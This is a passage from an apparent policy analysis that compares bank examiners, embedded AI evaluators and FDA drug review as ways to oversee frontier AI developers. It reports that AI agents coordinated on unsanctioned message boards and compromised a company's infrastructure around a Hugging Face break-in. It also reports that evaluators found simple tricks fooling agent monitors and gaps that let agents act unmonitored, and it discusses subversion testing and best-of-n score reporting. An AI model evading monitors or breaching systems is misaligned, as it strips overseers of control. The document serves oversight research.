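The supervisors also failed to act on the problems they did understand. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix known problems quickly. It counted 31 open findings when SVB failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In July 2022 SVB fell short in its own liquidity stress test, and its supervisors appear to have accepted management's explanation that the shortfall was merely "operational". Much as JPMorgan had replaced its VaR model before the London Whale losses, SVB changed its risk models' assumptions when the models gave unwelcome results, and its supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly.

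It is still unclear who was responsible for the delay. The inspector general's report suggests that senior officials had made formal action harder to start. The public documents do not show whether junior examiners wanted to go further and were overruled.

### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report said that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, weakened warnings by seeking consensus, and deferred to the banks. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting work. The New York Fed did not publish the report, which became public through the official inquiry into the crisis.

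Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her in 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts. In the recordings, examiners discuss a Goldman transaction that troubles them but hesitate to confront the bank about it. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit.

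Segarra chose what to record, and she was in a dispute with her employer. But the behaviour in the recordings resembles what Beim had heard from other staff two years before she arrived, which makes the recordings harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. In both accounts, staff could see the problem and had the legal power to pursue it, but the culture discouraged them.

### Tarullo's case that supervision is structurally weak

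Tarullo accepts that banks need supervision. Nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions. Regulators therefore set rules for things they can measure, such as capital, and need supervisors to notice when a bank follows the rules but becomes more dangerous than regulators intended, as SVB did. Tarullo doubts that supervisors can do this reliably, even under leaders who want them to be strict.

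Part of the difficulty is political. In good times most people want more credit, and few worry about bank failures. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on such loans.

The job has also grown faster than the staff. The combined assets of the five largest American bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than a threefold increase after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022.

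Supervisors also get lopsided feedback. A bank can complain to the agency's leaders or to Congress when an examiner asks for too much, but when an examiner asks for too little, nobody outside may find out until the bank is in trouble, perhaps years later.

Tarullo's most original point is that strong, conscientious leaders can make examiners less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of. These leaders identify risks and tell examiners to look for them, so the list of priorities grows. An examiner who neglects the list to pursue a hunch risks a reprimand, while one who works through it has a good defence if something else goes wrong. Supervisors told Tarullo that a future bank failure seemed unlikely, whereas the consequences of ignoring their superiors' priorities were immediate. Strong leadership can also burden banks with minor findings, because examiners want to show that they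 have covered every item.

The studies described earlier measure whether supervision reduces risk on average. Tarullo agrees that it does, so they don't refute this argument. He questions whether supervision is good enough to stop large failures at banks that comply with the rules, and he thinks the failures of SVB, Signature Bank and First Republic in 2023 suggest that it isn't.

Those three failures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they were not independent. First Republic might have survived if the other two had not frightened its depositors, as Tarullo himself says. Outsiders also do not know how many failures supervisors prevented. On the other hand, Hirtle and her co-authors could not study the largest banks, where Tarullo thinks supervision is hardest. The most reasonable conclusion is probably that supervision substantially reduces ordinary risks but cannot be relied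 on to catch unfamiliar ones. Such supervision would be worth having at an AI developer, but it would be poor protection where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Remedies for capture

Agencies can rotate examiners before the examiners become too attached to a bank. The OCC has generally moved the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. The agency loses some knowledge of the bank with each move, though the six-week blitz of 1986 suggests that examiners who don't know an institution can be effective, at least when the problems are serious and widespread.

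Cooling-off periods are meant to keep examiners from favoring a bank that might later hire them. Under federal law, a senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. Agarwal and his co-authors found no sign that the prospect of such jobs explained lenient ratings. Tarullo also argues that banks prefer to hire rigorous people, which would give examiners a reason to be tough. A short ban is still a sensible precaution, but it would not have reduced the deference Beim described, which came from the office's culture.

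In a horizontal review, examiners look at the same practice at several banks at once. A team that has worked at one bank for years may regard that bank's habits as normal until it sees how other banks handle the same risk. These reviews also help supervisors spot outliers and trends across the industry.

After the crisis, the Federal Reserve built this kind of comparison into its supervision of the largest banks. Committees brought together the teams for different banks, along with economists and market specialists, and let examiners raise a worry informally before committing to it. Tarullo thinks this helped, but people who had worked in the programme told him it had become rigid. He also thinks it is too expensive to extend to thousands of smaller banks.

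A cheaper reform would set deadlines for deciding whether to escalate a concern and name the officials who must decide. The Government Accountability Office suggested something similar after the 2023 bank failures. Examiners might still hesitate to raise a concern, but reviewers could later identify who had failed to pursue it.

Some economists propose paying examiners bonuses linked to the market price of their bank's shares and debt. Tarullo objects that prices cannot reflect problems investors do not know about, and that a bank may fail long after the responsible examiner has moved on.

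### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The American agencies have been reducing supervision since 2025. That October, the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%, and the OCC has also cut jobs. The OCC and the FDIC proposed to define unsafe practices mainly by the risk of material harm to a bank's finances, which would make it harder for examiners to object to poor controls that had not yet caused losses.

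The Federal Reserve then changed its ratings for large banks so that a bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve also began requiring specific approval for every horizontal review.

The changes respond to some real faults. Tarullo agrees that examiners have sometimes insisted on particular procedures when a bank's own methods worked just as well, and that they have paid too much attention to process. SVB's examiners also focused too much on process. But SVB went without a chief risk officer for most of its last year while its capital ratios looked healthy, and a supervisor who waited for its finances to worsen would have had very little time to act.

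The agencies may also have become easier for politicians to influence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to extend to the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve.

The effects of the cuts may not be visible until the next downturn. A 30% reduction is far smaller than the loss of supervisors in Little Rock, so the results there cannot simply be scaled down. But that episode does show that firms can take on more risk within months of losing their supervisors, and that rebuilding a team can take years.

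### Resident examiners at an AI developer

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies with the companies' consent, but bank examiners do not need a bank's consent for their access. An examiner with similar rights at a frontier developer could track changes in how the company used its own systems and see test results before the company summarised them. This would reveal to the regulator much of the hidden information described earlier.

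An examiner would find an AI developer harder to understand than a bank. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners missed a risk that finance textbooks explain, whereas an AI examiner would have to interpret safety tests whose meaning the developers dispute. The examiner might need help from specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning, and few people with those skills would accept a government salary.

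Some remedies for capture would also need adjusting. There are only a few frontier developers, so rotation would move examiners between direct competitors, and they would take knowledge of each company's methods with them. A long cooling-off period could deter recruits who might otherwise spend most of their careers in AI companies.

Horizontal reviews look more promising. After the Hugging Face break-in, a supervisor with a team at each developer could have checked how all of them isolated their tests.

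Examiners might also strengthen the position of employees who already have doubts. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that close supervision may work partly by giving a bank's risk managers more weight against colleagues who want short-term profits. They did not test this directly. But AI developers also have staff who object to releases or distrust the tests, and managers would find it harder to overrule them without good reason if an examiner was going to ask why.

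## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access close to an employee's. Like bank examiners, these embedded evaluators read internal documents, question staff and test controls. But they are not government officials, and they see only what the company has agreed to show them.

### The first assessments

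METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), written mostly by staff at the research organisation GovAI, reports that the tester found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity went unmonitored, and fairly basic tricks reliably fooled the monitors. METR thought that one flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed it.

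The next assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but worked there for six in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and they also had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used to coordinate. Three people could not read all of that in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that these were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

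The investigators could not query the main model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, but OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards from May and were still compromising its own infrastructure after 13 July. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, explains in a summary of the report that their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, or how well the company had investigated itself, which are questions a bank examiner would probably have started with.

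METR and Redwood also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. The public learned of the pilot on 22 October, ten weeks after it ended, and received only a broad summary rather than the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

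Both tests of monitoring found problems that the companies had missed. Only one or two people did the work, in about three weeks, so there may well be many more problems to find.

### Pledges in September and contracts in November

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, but Nadella warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

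Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and announced the arrangement on 18 September 2026 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

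OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

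The agreements differ a lot in how much they would help a regulator. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it is more like specialist consulting than outside inspection.

### Seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before work begins. Their recommendations go well beyond anything the companies had tried by September.

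| Question | Main options | GovAI paper's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| Information gathering | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | At the developer's discretion, periodic, after an event, or unannounced | A standing presence, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
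| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Written agreement on all four in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | Nobody, a senior employee, the board or the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

The paper concentrates on internal use because outsiders can hardly assess it without access to the company's systems. For example, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' activity went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The percentage alone would have reassured an official, but an evaluator with access could have asked which activity went unmonitored, or whether the figure counted those tests.

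A monitor can also raise an alarm that nobody reads in time. Charnock and her co-authors therefore recommend that evaluators follow alerts through to the person who reviews them. Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring, and METR's account of the March pilot does not mention any assessment of that stage.

One argument for keeping evaluators inside a company continuously is that their findings go out of date quickly. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked. Evaluators who stay can also test whether a fix works, which the July pilot did not do. Companies also have a harder time preparing for evaluators who are always there than for visitors. Bank supervisors learned this when some banks tidied up their accounts before an examination.

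### How the Apollo pilot works

Apollo Research's agreement is the most informative example because so much of it is public. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, whereas Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the team started when OpenAI signed the agreements, it will finish around mid-March 2027.

Apollo wants to know whether a model could covertly work against its developer's intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion, and whether the safeguards would notice. Apollo Research has argued that tests of the finished model will not be enough to settle this, and that outsiders should also look at how the developer responded to warning signs during training. In October it set out four claims that a developer's safety case would have to establish, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). At OpenAI the team will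 test these four:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

For the first claim, Apollo will get selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes that OpenAI made during training. Training problems can be accidental. Anthropic has reported that, because of a technical error, it based rewards partly on one model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This may have taught the model to write its reasoning for an audience, and a customer could not have discovered the error.

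The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that a model attempts subversion $k$ times and that a monitor catches each attempt with probability $d$. The chance that the log contains no alerts is

$$(1-d)^k.$$

Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read the model's reasoning and 52% when they could not. A model that made three attempts would therefore escape detection every time in 0.8% of cases if monitors could read its reasoning, and in 11% if they could not. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but real attempts would not be, since a model that had found a way past the monitor could use it again. If Apollo finds no subversion in OpenAI's logs, how reassuring that is will depend on what Apollo says about the fourth claim.

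Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Both are to describe methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up. In the July pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. However, in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The terms seem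 to have varied from one job to the next, so readers have to check them each time.

The rule about employees' statements is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information that rests on a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and publish the information if it finds one. If the logs are unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

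There is a respectable reason for this, since engineers can be mistaken and a company may not want gossip in a public report. If the company refused, Apollo's notice would at least let readers know that something had been withheld, and under the unravelling argument they would then assume the worst. But readers who don't know whether the engineer described a two-week failure or a trivial one can't assume anything very precise.

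### Is this employee-level access?

Several AI safety researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

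An employee who thinks a test was badly run may be willing to tell an outsider, but not with the company listening. The approved list therefore excludes some of the people an evaluator would most like to hear from. Von Arx also argues that employees help evaluators find their own blind spots, and it is hard to ask for a document without knowing it exists.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

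Part of the disagreement is about what "employee-like" access means, since employees' access varies by role. Charnock and colleagues mean parity with staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders ask for something similar in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), and add that evaluators should be able to speak candidly, one to one, with relevant staff. OpenAI's terms fall short of both standards, because a senior safety researcher would surely have Slack and could talk to colleagues without a list.

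Mowshowitz largely agrees but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this and that the partners are credible. He is more troubled that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord it signed at the White House in September and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. That omission will not matter much if the pilot leads to wider access.

### Three dismissals

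On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, including in work involving an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all posted publicly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

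The three then wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, and warned that their dismissal might discourage colleagues from speaking up. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They didn't specify the further breach in their statement, which is reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI explained that it generally keeps employment matters private.

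An outsider cannot tell from this who is right. The three may have broken a reasonable rule, and a company that gives outside evaluators access to its most sensitive systems needs rules about who can share what with them. But even if OpenAI was justified, its remaining staff have seen colleagues lose their jobs over work that involved an evaluator, and will probably be more careful about what they tell the next one. An approved list may help a little, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk.

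Korbak has since criticised the November agreements, arguing that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He has an obvious grievance, but he knows better than most how much the investigators in July and August could see.

### Why companies limit access

Security is the company's best argument for limiting evaluators' access, since someone who stole an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. But security is also a reason to embed evaluators, because on the premises they can use the company's equipment and need not send anything sensitive over the internet. In the July pilot, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and had an escort on site.

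Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators cannot give back what they have learned. Someone who has spent four months with a training team will have learned how its engineers approach problems, even without copying a file. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators will take such knowledge to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, logging what they look at, and requiring a cooling-off period before they can join a competitor. They note that an evaluator under strict terms could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to another developer.

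Inviting evaluators in also exposes a developer to legal risk. If an evaluator writes that the company's monitoring failed, a court might later demand the document. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, less scrupulous competitors can avoid this risk by not inviting evaluators in.

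Some of the proposed protections would do more harm than good. Keeping evaluators physically away from work outside their scope protects secrets, but it also means they miss chance remarks that lead to important findings. The GovAI paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. If companies could use such a clause secretly, the public would see only favorable reports, which is the selective disclosure that evaluators are there to prevent. An exit clause would be tolerable only if the evaluator could announce that the company had used it.

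### Compared with bank examiners

Bank examiners have a statutory right of access that banks cannot refuse, while embedded evaluators have only the access their contract gives them. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators therefore had no right to pursue questions that fell outside 7–13 July or concerned OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI did answer their queries about the data and supplied a fuller set of transcripts when they asked, but it could have refused.

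Banks do not choose their examiners, but Anthropic chose Accenture and OpenAI chose its four assessors. All five may be excellent, but each knows that the company can decline to renew the arrangement or invite someone else next time. Bank examiners have sometimes deferred to the banks they oversee even though the banks couldn't dismiss them, and evaluators whose access depends on a company's goodwill have a stronger reason to defer.

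Embedded evaluators do better than bank examiners at making their findings public. Outsiders learned what examiners had found at Silicon Valley Bank only after it had failed. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's training rewarded subversion, it can say so in public within months. Customers, journalists, legislators and other developers with the same fault could then respond. So far the record is mixed, because the July pilot produced a long private report and a short public one.

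Unlike examiners, evaluators cannot order fixes. METR and Redwood could only report that OpenAI said the flaws were fixed. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish which recommendations it accepts, with a plan and progress reports, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, they would have evaluators take the worst cases to a government agency, though this would work only if the agency had the power to act.

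Publication is almost the only power an embedded evaluator has. A bank examiner can accept secrecy because they can force a correction in private. Apollo's or METR's influence depends on the redaction clause.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

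METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic has discussed having METR take part in its embedded evaluation at METR's own expense. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

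The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the evaluator comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant used to pick and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

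They took 473 plants and divided them at random into two groups of roughly equal size. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

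Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The technicians found that 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

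Many of the auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more honestly under the new one. A few dishonest firms alone therefore cannot explain the old results. A plant did not need to bribe anyone, because an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the central pool from the effect of auditors knowing that someone might check their work.

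The AI Evaluator Forum's letter addresses part of this problem. Its signatories say that evaluators should not belong to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. They also want protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. That funding may matter most, because the prospect of the next contract skewed the audits in Gujarat, and a ban on payment by results would not have removed that incentive.

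Accenture's position looks weak by these standards. Anthropic chose it, pays it and sells AI services alongside it, so a harsh report could put more than the evaluation contract at risk. It is hard to see how the joint business group squares with the condition on other commercial business, unless one takes "significant" to mean something very large. None of this shows that Accenture will go easy on Anthropic. It has a reputation to protect and a good many other clients, and Anthropic has at least been open about how the funding works. (Several of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations themselves, and the condition would exclude some large competitors. It is still a sensible condition.)

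The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, which seems fair. But an evaluator that might later be sold to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest that the letter's ban on ownership doesn't quite cover.

Under an AI version of the Gujarat system, every frontier developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators. Purely random assignment would be awkward, because few organisations can do this work and they specialise in different risks. The body could still draw lots among those qualified for a particular job, or rotate them. More importantly, a developer could no longer drop an evaluator that embarrassed it.

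Re-checks might be easier to arrange and would not have to wait for a fund. The signatories already want each developer to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. One of these could repeat a random sample of another's tests. A second team could offer only a second opinion on conclusions that are judgements, such as how likely a model is to sabotage its developer. But it could repeat tests more exactly than the technicians in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's pollution readings, because a factory's emissions change from day to day. A developer can keep a checkpoint and its logs, so the second team can test the same model under the same conditions.

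## Drug approval: repeating the firm's analysis from its own data

The technicians in Gujarat exposed bad audits by remeasuring the factories' emissions. A drug agency can rarely repeat a clinical trial, which may take years and involve thousands of patients, but it can repeat the analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to submit individual patient records, and its own statisticians reanalyze them to check whether the drug did what the company claims.

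Companies comply because they may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Congress has made them show that their drugs are safe since 1938 and that they work since 1962. An AI developer can sometimes gain by not testing its model, but a drug company that skips its trials can't sell the drug.

### Steps to approval

The process usually goes like this:

1. Before anybody takes the drug, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to object, and it can stop a trial later.
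2. The company starts with small trials that look for side effects and a suitable dose. It then runs one or more large "pivotal" trials to show that the drug works. The plan for each one fixes the main outcome, the number of patients and the statistical method before anyone has seen the results. By law, the company must also enter most trials, except the earliest, in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.
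3. The company applies for approval and submits its trials, failures included, with a record of each patient's visits, test results and side effects in a standard electronic format.
4. FDA statisticians re-run the main analysis and try others, to see whether the result depends on a choice that the company made.
5. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare patients' charts with the data in the application. Without this step, statisticians who re-analysed invented data would simply get the company's answer again.
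6. The FDA decides, sometimes after consulting an outside advisory committee, and settles what the label may claim.
7. After approval, the company must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can order further studies.

One choice that statisticians check is how the firm counts patients who drop out. Suppose 100 people take a drug, 30 drop out and 42 of the other 70 improve. The success rate is 60% among those who finished but 42% among all who started. Many of the 30 may have left because the drug did not help or made them ill, so the lower figure is usually fairer. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* cites a review of antidepressants in which journal articles mainly counted only the patients who finished, while the analyses that the law required for regulators counted everyone who started.

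Patient records also let an agency check how a company classified events in its trials. According to the same article, companies had recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on antidepressants under headings such as "emotional lability" or "treatment failure". In 2004 the FDA had specialists at Columbia University reclassify the events in 24 trials of nine antidepressants in children and adolescents, without telling them which patients had taken the drug. About 4% of those on the drugs showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA then required its strongest warning on the label. A single company's trials would have had too few events to be sure of the pattern.

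### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most new drugs for the European Union and has relied more on the company's own analysis. In a 2022 document, EMA said it based its clinical assessment mainly on companies' summaries and study reports. Companies may include results for individual patients, but as PDF listings, which are hard to analyse, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. The agency has a legal right to request the data in a usable form but has not routinely done so.

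In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) reports that the pilot had taken in 13 applications by December 2025. That was a small fraction of the applications the agency handled in that time.

The early results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some benefit in having the data from the start, such as understanding the application better or having fewer questions for the company. The data helped most when a drug's benefits and risks were finely balanced. However, few assessors knew the data standards well, and the network of European agencies needed more statistical programmers. The companies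 had also volunteered, and a company with something to hide would presumably not have done so.

It is unclear whether Europe has suffered from doing less re-analysis. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), writing for the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications and found agreement on more than 90%. Re-analysis may seldom change the outcome, or Europe may benefit from American checks, since a company that expects the FDA to go through its data has a reason to prepare the same data carefully for every regulator.

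The EMA has been preparing to move closer to the American practice. Under the European Commission's proposal for new pharmaceutical legislation, every initial application would include patient-level data. The agency's target is 2028, according to the headline of Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. The EU published the final legislation on 3 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. Routine submission is therefore unlikely before then.

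### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, used the agency's files to find out how much trial evidence doctors weren't seeing. In a 2008 study, he and his colleagues searched the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving more than 12,000 patients. The figures below come from the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*.

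| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA's files held 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the full set, though all 12 still beat placebo in the full set.

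Published trials exaggerated the effect of some antidepressants more than others. Moving from the published trials to the FDA's data reduced the measured effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. A doctor using the published trials to choose between the two would have seen differences in reporting as well as differences between the drugs. Public comparisons of AI developers' safety scores could mislead in the same way if some companies publish more of their bad results than others.

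The problem extended beyond psychiatry. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) examined the trials behind new drugs of every kind approved in 2001 and 2002. More than a fifth of the trials were unpublished, and those with favourable results were much more likely to be published.

A regulator that has the full record does not necessarily share it, and the FDA's own disclosure had gaps too. When Irving Kirsch and his colleagues requested its files on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the public versions left out the average improvement in nine trials that had found no significant benefit.

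*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants and found that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared. Compulsory registration probably helped, though journals and companies changed other practices in the same years.

### Reporting the best of five runs

An AI developer can get a similar advantage from a single model by testing it more than once. Suppose a test measures how well a model can plan a cyberattack, and the developer and the regulator have agreed to treat a score below 45 as safe. The model's answers vary from run to run, so its scores do too. The scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50, which is over the limit, and a standard deviation of 5.

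A single run falls below 45 about 16% of the time, since 45 is one standard deviation below the mean. If the developer runs the test $n$ times and reports only the lowest score, its chance of passing is

$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^n.$$

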